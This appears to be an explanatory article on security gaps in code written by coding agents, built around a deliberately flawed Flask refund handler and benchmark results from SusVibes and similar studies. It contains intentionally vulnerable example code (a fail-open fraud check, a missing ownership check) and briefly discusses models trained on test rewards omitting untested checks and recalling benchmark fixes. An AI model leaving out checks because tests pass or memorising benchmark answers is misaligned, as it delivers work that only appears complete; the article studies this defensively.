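# Missing exception handling and other logic gaps in code generated by language models: how they become vulnerabilities and how to find them

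## What missing logic is and how it becomes a vulnerability

Missing logic is code that a program needs to be correct or safe but that its author never wrote. For example, a payment function may have no upper limit on the amount, or a web page may show an invoice to anyone who enters its number. Programmers have always left such gaps, and so do language models, which now write a large share of new code. The models often work as coding agents, which plan a change, edit the files, run commands and tests, and deliver the result. A person who asks for a feature usually describes what the software should do and seldom lists what it should refuse. The resulting code can do everything requested and pass its tests, yet still make payments that are not owed.

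The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the US non-profit MITRE maintains, is a numbered public catalogue of the types of mistake that can lead to security holes. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* uses "missing" for a behaviour that the developer has not attempted and "incorrect" for one that the developer attempted but got wrong. A reviewer reading the code may notice an incorrect check, such as one with the wrong comparison sign, but has to know the rule already to notice that a check is missing. Analysis software often lacks that knowledge too. MITRE warns that automatic analysis may find nothing when the rule is particular to one business, such as how much a shop refunds, because breaking the rule produces no clear error in the code.

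### Exceptions, guard conditions and authorization

An exception is a signal that a program raises when an operation cannot complete normally, for instance when a network call gets no answer in time. It stops the current code and passes up through the calling functions until it meets a handler, a block of code for that kind of exception. In Python a handler begins with `except`:

```python
try:
    send_receipt(order)
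except TimeoutError:
    queue_for_retry(order)
```

If no handler catches an exception, it ends the request or the whole program, depending on how the program runs. A handler can also do harm by ignoring the exception. For example, `except Exception: pass` catches nearly every exception and does nothing, so the program continues as if the failed operation had succeeded. Programmers call this a swallowed exception.

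A guard condition is a test that rejects bad input or a bad state before the code continues, as in `if amount <= 0: abort(400)`, where 400 is the HTTP status code for a bad request.

Authorization means deciding whether an identified user may perform a particular action on a particular object. It follows authentication, which only establishes who the user is, for example through a login page. In a shop's code, the line `if order.buyer_id != current_user.id: abort(403)` is an authorization check that rejects requests from anyone who did not place the order.

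When a security check breaks, it fails open if the program allows the action and fails closed if the program refuses it. In an exception handler, the difference can be as small as `return True` or `return False`. According to MITRE's *CWE-636*, the catalogue entry for failing open, the weakness typically comes from a wish to "fail functional", which keeps the product running and saves on administration and support. But if a shop's fraud check fails closed, honest customers have to wait for their refunds while it is down.

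### A refund program with five omissions

The program below handles `POST /orders/{id}/refund`, the request that a customer's browser sends to an online shop to ask for a refund. The code follows the conventions of Flask, a Python web framework. The names `db`, `fraud_service` and `provider` stand for the shop's database, an outside service that checks whether a refund looks fraudulent, and the company that moves the money.

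```python
@app.post("/orders/<int:order_id>/refund")
@login_required
def refund(order_id):
    order = db.get_order_or_404(order_id, lock=True)
    amount = int(request.json["amount"])        # whole dollars

    if db.refund_recorded(order.id):
        return {"error": "already refunded"}, 409
    if not fraud_check_allows(order, amount):
        return {"error": "refused"}, 403

    provider.pay(order.buyer_account, amount)
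    db.add_ledger_row(order.id, amount)
    return {"refunded": amount}, 200


def fraud_check_allows(order, amount):
    try:
        return fraud_service.allows(order.id, amount, timeout=2)
    except TimeoutError:
        return True
```

The program first loads the order and locks it, so that two requests for the same order cannot run at once. The shop allows one refund per order, full or partial, and records it as a row in the ledger, which lists money paid out. If the ledger has no such row and the fraud service allows the refund, the provider sends the amount to the buyer's account and the program writes the row. Neither the fraud service nor the provider has the price of the order. An unhandled exception ends the request with the general error code 500, and the server keeps running.

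The code reads cleanly, and it has five omissions.

1. Nothing compares the order's buyer with the logged-in user. Any customer can refund any order by changing the number in the address.
2. The amount has no lower or upper bound. A customer who paid 100 can request 10,000, or −40.
3. If the fraud service takes longer than two seconds, the handler returns `True` and the refund goes ahead. The check fails open.
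4. If `db.add_ledger_row` fails, the provider has already sent the money. The ledger then has no row for the refund, the "already refunded" guard lets the next request through, and the buyer can collect again.
5. Nothing limits how many requests a customer may send.

An ordinary test of this program would request a refund of 40 on an order of 100. Here `buyer` is a simulated browser logged in as the order's buyer. Stand-ins replace the two outside services. The one for the fraud service returns yes, and the one for the provider accepts the payment.

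```python
def test_refund(buyer, order_of_100):
    url = f"/orders/{order_of_100.id}/refund"
    reply = buyer.post(url, json={"amount": 40})
    assert reply.status_code == 200
    assert reply.json == {"refunded": 40}
    assert db.refund_recorded(order_of_100.id)
```

The test passes. The order exists and has no earlier refund, the fraud service approves the refund, the provider pays 40, the ledger gets a new row, and the reply has code 200 and the right amount. The test runs every line of `refund` that does useful work. But it logs in as the rightful buyer, picks an amount between 0 and 100, gets a prompt answer from the fraud service, writes to a healthy database and sends a single request. Each of these conditions avoids triggering one of the omissions, so a second test that refunded 60 under the same conditions would miss them too.

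### Four kinds of omission

Without input and boundary checks, a program processes values its author did not anticipate, such as the unbounded amount or an uploaded file of any size.

Exception handling is missing or harmful when a program has no response, or an unsafe one, to the failure of an operation it depends on. The refund program has no response to a failed ledger write. It does handle a timeout from the fraud service, but unsafely, because it lets the refund proceed. If the service refuses the connection outright, Python raises a different exception, which this handler does not catch, and the request ends before any money moves. The same check therefore fails open when the service is slow and, only by luck, fails closed when it is down.

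Missing authorization lets a user act on something that belongs to someone else. The first omission in the refund program is the most familiar form, an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), in which a user reaches another user's data by changing an identifier. A hasty reader can mistake the decorator `@login_required` for access control, but it only checks that the user is logged in.

Missing application-wide controls, such as rate limits or protection against forged requests, are fixed in a different place from the other gaps. These controls normally cover every address of an application, and they may sit in a gateway in front of it. A reviewer who reads only the function `refund` therefore cannot tell whether the shop lacks a rate limit. The shop in this example does lack one, because it has no gateway and sets no limit anywhere else.

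### When an omission is a vulnerability

CWE numbers types of weakness. A separate body, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, numbers individual vulnerabilities in particular products, and so has had to settle what counts as one. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a vulnerability is an instance of one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit, with harm to confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (whether records and money are as they should be) or availability (whether the service works). Applied to an omission, that comes to four conditions, all of which have to hold:

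1. an attacker can reach the code;
2. the attacker can bring about the condition that the code does not handle;
3. nothing later refuses the action;
4. the result harms confidentiality, integrity or availability.

The missing ownership check meets all four. Suppose order 1002 belongs to Ana, and Ben, another customer, requests a refund of 1 dollar on it. Ben can reach the code because any logged-in customer can. He triggers the unhandled condition by entering 1002 instead of his own order number. The fraud service receives the order number and the amount but not Ben's identity, so it has no basis for refusing the request, and the provider sends Ana a dollar. Ben gains nothing, but the refund still causes harm. The ledger now contains an unauthorized refund, and when Ana returns her goods, the program responds "already refunded". Ben could use a short script to do this to every order in the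 shop.

By contrast, a request with no amount makes `request.json["amount"]` raise an exception. No handler catches it, so the sender gets error 500 instead of a clear message. An attacker can reach this code and trigger the failure at will, but the request ends before any money moves, and only the sender sees the error. This omission is only a bug, as the CVE Program tells its numbering organisations not to treat behaviour without a security impact as a vulnerability. However, if the shop ran its server in a debugging mode that prints source code and internal values on the error page, the same error would leak information, and the omission would meet the fourth condition.

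The third condition often depends on software that someone else runs. If the provider refused to refund more than the buyer had paid, the missing upper bound would do no damage unless the shop switched to a provider without that check. The second condition is hard to meet for the timeout and the ledger failure, since an attacker needs the fraud service to be slow or the database to fail at the right moment. The missing rate limit makes this easier because a flood of refund requests can overload both. MITRE calls this a chain, in which a "primary" weakness creates the conditions for a "resultant" one. Even without a flood, a buyer who gets an error during a database outage, and then finds the refund has arrived anyway, can request it again.

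Sources disagree about whether a crash is a security problem. O'Reilly's *Failure to Handle Errors Correctly*, a chapter of *24 Deadly Sins of Software Security*, counts any fault that makes a program crash or restart as denial of service, and so as a possible security problem, especially in server code. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of curl, a widely used tool and library for transferring data, treats a crash caused by a malicious server as probably only a bug if the server can do nothing worse. The maintainers reason that such a server could already stall or send enormous amounts of data, and that applications should be able to survive an ordinary crash. They take much the same view of small memory leaks, but allow that a large one can be a security problem. In both cases the answer depends on who loses service. A crash in curl mostly interrupts a transfer from the server that caused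 it, whereas a crash of the shop's server would cut off every other customer.

Whether a missing rate limit counts as a vulnerability is also a matter of judgement. The CVE Program does not consider a brute-force flood a vulnerability in its target, but the organisations that assign CVE numbers may count a lack of common defences against floods as one. The case for counting it is fairly strong in the refund program, because a flood there does more than slow the site.

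### Where the omissions fall in CWE and the OWASP Top 10

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a ranked list of web application risks that many companies use as a baseline. The tenth category in OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) is new: A10:2025, Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions. It groups 24 CWE entries on improper error handling, logical errors, failing open and related faults. OWASP's description, reprinted in the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026), distinguishes three failings: a program may not prevent an unusual situation, may not identify it as it happens, or may respond badly or not at all afterwards. The fraud-check handler identifies the timeout but responds badly, and the ledger failure gets no response. OWASP lists "fraudulent transactions"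 among the results of such failings.

Missing exception handling falls under OWASP's category A10. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* includes uncaught exceptions (CWE-248), unchecked return values (CWE-252) and errors that a program detects but does not act on (CWE-390). Missing authorization falls under A01, Broken Access Control, which OWASP ranks first. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025* has 40 entries, including missing authorization in general (CWE-862) and unverified ownership (CWE-283).

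The other two kinds, missing input validation and missing application-wide controls, match the OWASP categories less closely. OWASP names missing input validation as a cause of exceptional conditions, but the A10 list has no general entry for it, only narrower ones such as a missing parameter (CWE-234) or division by zero (CWE-369). A refund of 10,000, for example, raises no error, and the program processes it like any other refund. Application-wide controls are only partly covered. A01 includes cross-site request forgery (CWE-352), in which an attacker's page makes a user's browser send a request the user did not intend, but neither list includes rate limiting.

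| Omission in the refund program | Kind | Closest CWE entry | 2025 category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Ownership not checked | Authorization | CWE-639, Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key | A01 |
| 2. Amount without bounds | Input and boundary checks | CWE-1284, Improper Validation of Specified Quantity in Input | Neither A01 nor A10 |
| 3. Timeout counts as "allowed" | Exception handling | CWE-636, Not Failing Securely | A10 |
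| 4. Paid refund goes unrecorded | Exception handling | CWE-460, Improper Cleanup on Thrown Exception | A10 |
| 5. No limit on requests | Application-wide controls | CWE-770, Allocation of Resources Without Limits or Throttling | Neither A01 nor A10 |

A reviewer writing up a finding should cite the specific CWE entry, such as CWE-639, because MITRE prohibits using category numbers for individual vulnerabilities. OWASP's ranking is a poor guide to how often logic is missing. OWASP found at least one A01 weakness in an average of 3.73% of the applications tested, but says that its data largely cover what the industry can test for automatically. An automated test can show that Ben can open order 1002, but someone has to specify that the order belongs to Ana.

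## How often generated code works but is insecure

Reviewers of a coding agent's work should expect missing checks even when every test passes. The best evidence comes from experiments in which agents build features that human programmers once built with a security hole. The strongest agents of autumn 2026 produce working code more than four times in five, but over half of that working code has the same hole. The insecure share is probably lower for everyday features, many of which carry no such risk, but these experiments don't measure it.

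### How SusVibes tests an agent

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests for 100 open-source Python projects, to test whether an agent's code works and whether it is secure. "Vibe coding" means letting a model write software with little review. Each task goes through five steps.

1. The researchers take a past change in which a project's developers repaired a vulnerability and added tests for it. They go back to the version just before the repair.
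2. A coding agent deletes the vulnerable feature from that version, along with some of the code around it.
3. A second agent writes a request for the missing feature, under instructions to describe the behaviour and leave out security. A third agent compares the request with the developers' repaired code, to confirm that the request gives grounds for everything in it.
4. The agent under test receives the project and the request, and writes the feature. It can run its code and revise it.
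5. The researchers run the project's functional tests on the result, and then the security tests from the repair.

A solution counts as a functional pass if it passes the functional tests, and as a secure pass if it also passes the security tests. Before accepting a task, the researchers confirmed that the old vulnerable code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and that the repaired code passed both. Five software engineers also reviewed the security tests so that a secure solution would not fail just because it differed from the developers' solution.

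One of the tasks concerns `aiohttp_session`, a library that keeps users logged in to a website. A session has a maximum age, after which the user should have to log in again. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code that stored the maximum age and read the session's creation time but never compared the two. Sessions never expired, so anyone who had copied a user's session cookie months earlier could still use it. A test that saves a session and immediately reads it back would still pass.

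Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code most often when running in SWE-agent, an open-source framework that lets a model read files, edit them and run commands. Of its 186 solutions, 106 (57.0%) worked, but only 22 (11.8%) were both working and secure, so 79% of the working code was vulnerable. None of the other eleven combinations of model and framework produced working, secure code for more than 12.9% of the tasks.

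Hints about the vulnerability helped little. When the researchers named the type of weakness in the prompt, the secure pass rate rose by 3.3 percentage points. When they had the agent pick likely weaknesses from a list before coding, the secure pass rate rose by 2.7 points and the functional pass rate fell by 7. The security gains amount to five or six tasks in a single run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

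The feature requests contained no security guidance, but even when the researchers gave no hints, they added a general reminder to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. A prompt that only described the wanted features might have produced worse results.

A solution that passes the security tests may still be insecure. The tests, which average between three and four per task, check only for the flaw that the developers fixed.

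### Scores in the Agent Security League

Endor Labs, which sells code security tools, runs new agents on SusVibes and publishes the scores as the Agent Security League. *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) describes the method. The company started from an earlier version of SusVibes with 200 tasks and excluded 21 from the scores because their security tests were too strict, leaving 179. One test required an error message with the exact words "Spaces are not allowed", which an agent could match only by luck or by copying. As in the original study, the prompt asks the agent to follow security best practices but does not reveal that the code once had a vulnerability.

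Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's agent Claude Code, scored 87.2% on function and 37.4% on security (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*). GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's agent Codex, scored 82.1% on function and 34.1% on security (Compagna, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*). Both results date from September.

Reviewers seldom see code that fails its tests, so they need to know how much of the working code is secure. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reports that Fable 5.1 produced working solutions for 156 of 179 tasks, and 67 of those solutions (43%) were secure. The other 57% left the flaw in place. Haynes adds that identifying the 67 secure solutions requires checking all 156. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, the review would cost $7,800, compared with $672 for the agent's whole run.

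The scores have risen since spring. The March and April figures below come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and reflect the company's rescoring in June. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent.

| Agent and model | Tested in 2026 | Functional pass | Secure pass | Secure share of functional passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 78.2% | 10.6% | 13.6% |
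| Codex, GPT-5.4 | March | 63.1% | 21.8% | 34.5% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |

The share of Claude Code's working solutions that were secure tripled in six months. Codex's share began much higher and rose by 7 percentage points, after a dip in July.

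### What limits the comparison

The largest complication is that a model may remember the developers' fix from its training data, since the tasks come from public projects. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes solutions that reproduced long comments from the real fix word for word, or cited CVE numbers that appeared nowhere in the task. Endor Labs counts such solutions as failures.

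This rule changes the ranking. If recalled repairs counted, Claude Opus 5 would have 46.4% secure passes and Fable 5.1 would have 41.3%. Without them, Opus 5 drops to 32.4%. The rule also makes Fable 5.1 look like a larger improvement on its predecessor, Fable 5.0. The secure share of working solutions rose from 32% to 43% under the published scoring, but only from 41% to 44% with recalled repairs counted. A recalled repair is still secure code, but a company's private software has no published repair to recall, so the lower scores better indicate what its reviewers will see.

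The later entry for Fable 5.2 is even harder to interpret because Endor Labs removed 63 of its solutions, judging that the model had recalled them, according to the company's *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. Fable 5.2 is level with Fable 5.1 on security. Its functional score is lower, but because of the removals, this does not show that it writes less working code. Dividing the security score by the functional score suggests that 57% of its working solutions are secure, but the removals distort that figure too much to compare it with Fable 5.1's.

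Endor Labs has also changed its scoring method. The earlier method counted how many tests failed, not which ones, so one solution for the image library Pillow was marked secure after failing its only security test. The June rescoring raised GPT-5.4's security score from 17.3% to 21.8%. Published scores have changed since then too. Compagna (2026), in *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol*, reported a security score of 23.5% for that model in July, but the company's September posts list it at 20.1%. Two posts published four days apart list Fable 5.1 at 37.4% and 36.9%.

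Each agent attempts each task once, so its score could vary by a few points by chance. When Compagna had one agent repeat 20 tasks ten times, the agent's rate of secure passes ranged from 25% to 35%. Chance could therefore explain the gap of about 3 points between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which is too small to rank them, but not the rise from 10.6% to 37.4% in Claude Code.

Endor Labs has a commercial interest in low scores, and its leaderboard page advertises a security product for coding agents. But the tasks and tests came from university researchers, whose own results show the same gap between working code and secure code. Endor Labs also reran four of the original combinations, and each score was within 6 points of the published one.

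Scores also depend on whether the model writes a new program or changes an existing one. In BaxBench, another benchmark, models build a new server program from a written description. Compagna cites a score of 56.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with no security reminder in the prompt, counting only solutions that were both correct and secure. In the Agent Security League, the same model scored 8.4% running in Claude Code. Part of the difference comes from the choice of SusVibes tasks, all of which have a known trap. But an agent that changes an existing project also has to find out how that project does its security checks.

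### Why models leave out checks

The simplest reason is that a missing check raises no error. Coding agents run their code and fix whatever fails. The refund program passes its test with all five omissions, so an agent that ran that test would have no reason to revise the code. Haynes gives a real example from the Vyper compiler. The secure code copies an array's contents before it stores the array's new length. If those two steps are swapped, every functional test still passes, but the compiled program can write outside the array.

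Prompts that name only features also contribute to insecure code. Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code and Codex build the same web application in two frameworks, using prompts that listed the features but left security unspecified. They then tried 33 attacks on the code. Both agents scored 92–96% with FastAPI, a Python framework, and 73–75% with Next.js, a JavaScript one. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the gap to checks that FastAPI supplies automatically. When the framework did not supply these checks, the agents often failed to write them.

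Prompts that don't mention security cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the SusVibes agents were given a general reminder about it, and even telling them the name of the weakness helped little. They were also poor at recognizing the risk themselves. When Zhao and colleagues had the agent pick likely weaknesses from the list, it picked about seven per task, although most tasks had only one. But its picks still missed a third of the real weaknesses in the tasks it went on to solve securely, and 44% in those where its code worked but was vulnerable.

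Sometimes the information an agent needs is in another file. In an old version of the home-automation program Home Assistant, anyone on the network could read the error log, because the program served it as a static file and static files bypassed the login check. Fable 5.1 is the only agent in the league to have avoided this flaw. According to Compagna, it read the code for logins and static files before its first edit and noted the bypass.

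The SusVibes results fit this explanation, but the numbers are small. Of Claude 4 Sonnet's 22 secure passes in SWE-agent, 20 came from the 130 tasks whose reference solution changes a single file, and two came from the 56 tasks that need changes in several files. The multi-file tasks are harder overall, and their functional pass rate was also lower, at 34% compared with 67%. But even among the working solutions, 23% were secure on single-file tasks and about 11% on multi-file tasks.

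Training may be another cause, though the evidence is indirect. Some developers train coding models by rewarding them when their code passes tests. If the tests don't cover the case a check is meant to handle, as is common with error handling, the model gets the same reward with or without the check. Zhao and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. In SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro had twice as many functional passes as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on tasks that both could solve, its solutions were secure only 1.3 times as often. In the other two frameworks, the newer model did no better than the older one on this measure. However, the two models differ in many other ways. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Endor Labs tested the explanation directly by training one model twice, with and without security tests in the reward.

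Generated code is also shorter than human code and has fewer branches, as would be expected if models leave out guard conditions. But a short function may do less, so its length alone does not show that a check is missing.

### Whether human code is better

The evidence on whether human code is more secure than generated code is mixed, and one large study favours the models on exception handling. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) took 507,044 Python and Java functions from open-source projects and had three models write each one from its description. They then checked all four versions with Semgrep, a static analysis tool that searches code for patterns matching known weaknesses without running the code.

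Semgrep flagged human-written functions less often than generated ones. In Python, it flagged 5.6% of the human functions and between 5.7% and 8.0% of the generated ones, depending on the model. In Java, it flagged 3.0% of the human functions and between 6.1% and 19.6% of the generated ones.

However, Semgrep reported more cases of CWE-754, failing to check for unusual or exceptional conditions, in the human Python code than in code from any of the models: 13,157, compared with 8,214 for Qwen2.5-Coder, 1,539 for ChatGPT and none for DeepSeek-Coder. This weakness made up half of all security findings in the human Python code. Cotroneo and colleagues take this as confirmation that human programmers frequently leave out exception handling.

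That does not show that the models handle exceptions better. The human Python functions averaged 13 lines and the generated ones between 4 and 7, so the human code probably contained more operations that could fail. The models are also old, and the ChatGPT version dates from April 2023. Most importantly for this subject, Semgrep finds risky patterns in the code that is present, without information about a business's own rules. It also analyzed each function alone, so it could not detect whether another part of the project made the missing check.

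Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, extended the comparison to 787,562 functions and added C. Generated code again had more security findings than human code in Python and Java, but in C, where programmers manage memory by hand, it had fewer serious memory-safety findings. They also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks from a set they had selected as prone to problems. The analysers reported security findings on about a third of these tasks, but because of how the set was selected, this figure doesn't represent the rate in ordinary code.

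SusVibes doesn't show whether models or people write more secure code either. Every task in it began with human code that worked but was vulnerable, so the original programmers would score 100% on function and 0% on security. Fable 5.1 scores higher on security only because the researchers chose features that people had got wrong. A fair comparison would give the same requests to programmers who had never seen the fixes. Until someone does that, reviewers have no good reason to look less carefully for missing checks in human code than in generated code.

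### Veracode's 45%

The most widely quoted figure on the security of generated code, that 45% of it fails security tests, comes from Veracode, another company that sells security tools. The figure has barely changed: *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) reports that Veracode's average pass rate was 56% in 2026, up from 55% the year before. The average covers more than 100 models, and the best one in the summer results, GPT-5.5, had a pass rate of 68%.

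Veracode's 45% figure comes from tasks built around four weakness types: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, log injection and weak cryptography. Each task requires code that can be written in a safe or an unsafe form, and a scanner can recognize the unsafe one. For example, the code can insert a user's text directly into a database query, or pass it separately so that the database cannot run it as a command. The figure does not measure omitted logic, such as a missing ownership check, a refund without an upper limit or a swallowed exception. A model could therefore pass every Veracode task and still write the refund program with all five of its omissions.

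## Listing the required checks before reading the code

A reviewer can notice a missing check only by already knowing the rule it enforces, so a review should start with a list of required checks, written without looking at the code. Someone who opens the refund program first will see the "already refunded" guard and agree that an order should get only one refund. But the function never mentions the order's price, so nothing in it reminds the reader that a refund could exceed that price.

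The request given to the coding agent can't replace the list, because it usually covers only features. Chip design has the same problem. *Unsaid, Unsafe?* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenTitan, an open-source chip project that requires its designers to list the protections in each component. They had listed 283 protections for 28 components, all in configuration files separate from the descriptions of what the components do. The researchers then had five models write code for 98 chip designs in four hardware languages, working from functional descriptions alone. The code passed the functional tests in 73–79% of cases but passed both the functional and the security tests in only 8–32%. The researchers had deliberately withheld the security requirements, and a reviewer working from the same descriptions would not have known them either.

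### Five questions about each operation

An operation is anything that shows data, changes data or moves money, such as a web request, a nightly job or a command for support staff. The reviewer can take the operations' names from the code, for example from its list of web addresses, to avoid missing one. The rules should come from outside the code: the terms of sale, the people responsible for the money or the data, contracts with outside services, and records of past incidents. For each operation, the reviewer writes down the answers to five questions.

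1. Who may do it, and to which records?
2. Which inputs are valid, and what state must the record be in?
3. What must be true afterwards?
4. What should happen if each outside call fails?
5. How often may one person do it?

The fourth question takes the most thought. OWASP's *Codereview Error Handling* lists four sources of failure: an unmet business condition, the environment the program runs in, the other systems it depends on, and hardware. Another system can reject the request, respond too late, or do the work but fail to confirm it. If the failed call was a security check, the code should fail closed, as OWASP's *Fail Securely* advises.

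Each answer should name a result that someone can check, such as "a request from anyone but the buyer gets a 403 and moves no money" rather than "refunds are secure". One rule may need several entries. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a chip component that handles secrets must erase them before it finishes, erase them after an error or a cancelled operation, and never expose leftovers on its outputs. A reviewer who listed only the first requirement could approve a design that leaks secrets after an error.

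The list should also record any risks the business decides to accept. Yardeni (2026), in *What's New in ASVS v5*, recommends sorting every risk, before any coding, into those the program must address and those the business accepts. In Yardeni's example, a service that sends login codes by text message has to stop attackers from guessing codes, but the business accepts that an attacker might take over a customer's phone number. If nobody knows the answer to a question, the reviewer should list it as open and ask whoever is responsible for the rule.

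### What a public catalogue can supply

OWASP's *Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* is a free catalogue of security requirements for web applications. The current version, 5.0.0, dates from May 2025. It is most useful as a reminder of questions to ask. The *ASVS Index* lists sections on authorization (V8), input validation (V2.2), business logic (V2.3), limits on automated use (V2.4), simultaneous requests (V15.4) and error handling (V16.5). Item numbers can change between versions, so OWASP recommends including the version in citations, as in v5.0.0-15.4.2.

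That item requires a program to perform a check and the action that depends on it as a single step. Reviewers easily forget it because code that breaks the rule works when requests arrive one at a time. Yardeni demonstrates the problem with a program that should allow five attempts at a login code. The program read the attempt count, compared it with the limit and then increased the count in separate steps, and 47 of 50 attempts got through.

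The catalogue doesn't contain the rules of a particular business, so the reviewer still has to ask the shop for its rule on refund amounts. Under version 4's item *11.1.5 The application has business logic limits or validation*, the reviewer verifies that limits exist, but the team has to work out what they should be. OWASP's *Application Security Verification Standard 4.0.3*, released in 2021, gives the example of a bank that might block more than five transfers an hour of over 1,000 euros each, and adds that requirements will differ greatly between systems. The catalogue is more helpful for failures. OWASP's *4.1.5 Access controls fail securely including when an exception occurs* states a complete rule in its title, and a reviewer can apply it to the shop's fraud check almost unchanged.

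### The list for the refund program

Suppose the shop's managers give the reviewer these rules. Only the buyer may request a refund, once per order, for at most the price paid. The shop pays refunds on request and accepts that a few buyers will keep the goods. Nobody needs to send more than five refund requests an hour. The reviewer writes the first two columns of the table below from these rules and the five questions, and fills in the third while reading the code.

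| Question | Required check | What the program does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may do it? | Visitors who are not logged in get no refund | `@login_required` turns them away |
| Who may do it? | Only the order's buyer can get it refunded | No check (omission 1) |
| Valid inputs | The amount is a whole number of dollars, from 1 to the price paid | No bounds (omission 2) |
| Valid state | The order exists and has no earlier refund | Checks both |
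| Valid state | The buyer has returned the goods | No check, but the shop accepts this risk |
| True afterwards | Two simultaneous requests lead to one refund | The lock makes the second request wait |
| True afterwards | Every payment has one ledger row with the same amount | Has no row if the ledger write fails (omission 4) |
| Fraud service fails | No money moves, whether the service is slow or down | Pays after a timeout (omission 3) |
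| Provider fails | If the provider refuses, the ledger gets no row. If it does not answer, the shop finds out whether it paid before trying again | Handles a refusal correctly, but lets the buyer try again after a missing answer |
| Database fails before payment | No money moves | The exception ends the request first |
| How often? | At most five requests per customer per hour | No limit (omission 5) |

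For each check on the list, the reviewer looks for the code that performs it. If the function has no such code, the framework, a gateway or an outside service may still perform the check, so the reviewer looks there before reporting a gap.

The entry on the provider shows a second way for a payment to go unrecorded. The provider may send the money but lose its connection to the shop before it can confirm. `provider.pay` then raises an exception before the program writes the ledger row. The result is the same as when the ledger write fails, even though the database is working.

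The list is also useful for more than reading the code. A reviewer can expand the entries on who may act into a table of users and permitted actions, and use the entries on failures to choose which faults to inject in tests. A developer can also give the model the whole list before it writes any code.

### How an incomplete list hid vulnerabilities

*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) shows what a list of required checks can reveal about generated code and what happens when the list is incomplete. The study is by Vanta, a company that sells compliance software. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 each wrote the four programs in the table below twice, once from a neutral prompt and once from the same prompt with an added sentence saying that the data was sensitive and the work was subject to SOC 2. Auditors use SOC 2 to assess how a company protects its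 customers' data.

Before generating any code, the researchers wrote lists of 12 to 15 yes-or-no items, which they then used to score all 24 programs. SOC 2 sets objectives and does not prescribe technical measures, so the items are Vanta's interpretation. Each percentage is the share of items that a program satisfied.

| Program | Neutral prompt | With the SOC 2 sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Login service | 79–86% | 86–89% |
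| Configuration of a database on Amazon's cloud | 77–88% | 100% |
| Upload page for files with names and email addresses | 50–75% | 92–100% |
| Tool that stores files on Amazon S3 | 47–50% | 87–100% |

With the neutral prompt, the models included protections that are normally written as part of such code. The login services hashed passwords, and the database configurations turned on encryption, a standard setting. The models more often left out protections that need a separate step, such as logging access to stored files or deleting old ones. Vanta's researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results. They had predicted that the database configurations would score 40–60%, because they expected models to be weak at infrastructure of any kind.

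Some of the missing protections made no difference because Amazon has encrypted new S3 storage and blocked public access to it by default since 2023. Counting those two protections as satisfied raises the score of the two older models on the S3 tool from 47% to 60%. A reviewer using such a list should check what the platform already does before reporting a gap.

The researchers also had a list of four insecure acts that no program should commit: opening storage to the public, storing passwords with weak protection or none, writing a password or key into the code, and logging personal data. They found none of these in the first 16 programs, which came from Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Suspecting that the list was too short, they added five more kinds, including missing ownership checks and debugging modes left on, and searched the same files again. This time they found three serious vulnerabilities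 in two upload programs, both written from the neutral prompt. (The paper's summary counts three programs, but its table of defects names only two.)

Fable 5's program had a debugging console where an attacker could run code on the server, and it let people download documents without logging in. Opus 4.8's program also allowed downloads without a login, and had a page that showed every stored name and email address. A reviewer who asked who may perform each operation, including downloads, would have found the missing access checks. The researchers chose the five additions after reading the code, so the longer list may also have gaps. They treat their count of insecure acts as a minimum.

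Their automatic scorer, which searched the code for text patterns, was also unreliable. The researchers compared its results on those 16 programs with those of an AI grader that judged what the code did. The two disagreed on 27 of 216 items, and the pattern scorer gave the lower score in 21 of them. For example, it failed a database configuration that kept backups for 30 days, because the number was in a variable and not on the line the scorer checked. It also passed one of Opus 5's configurations in which deleting a non-production database left no final backup, because the setting depended on a condition. A list entry should therefore describe the result, such as "deleting the database leaves a backup", and a person or a test should confirm it.

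The published percentages include corrections made by hand. The researchers rechecked every item the scorer had marked as failed but not every item it had marked as passed, so some scores may be too high. They generated each program only once, so a difference of one or two items, or about 7 to 17 percentage points, could be due to chance.

### How lists go wrong

A list of checks drawn from the code will lack any check the code lacks. If a reviewer or a model inferred the shop's rules from the refund program, the list would include the rule that any logged-in customer may request a refund for any order, and the program would pass. Reading the code can suggest further entries, as it did for Vanta's researchers, but the reviewer should confirm the rule behind each one with someone who knows the business.

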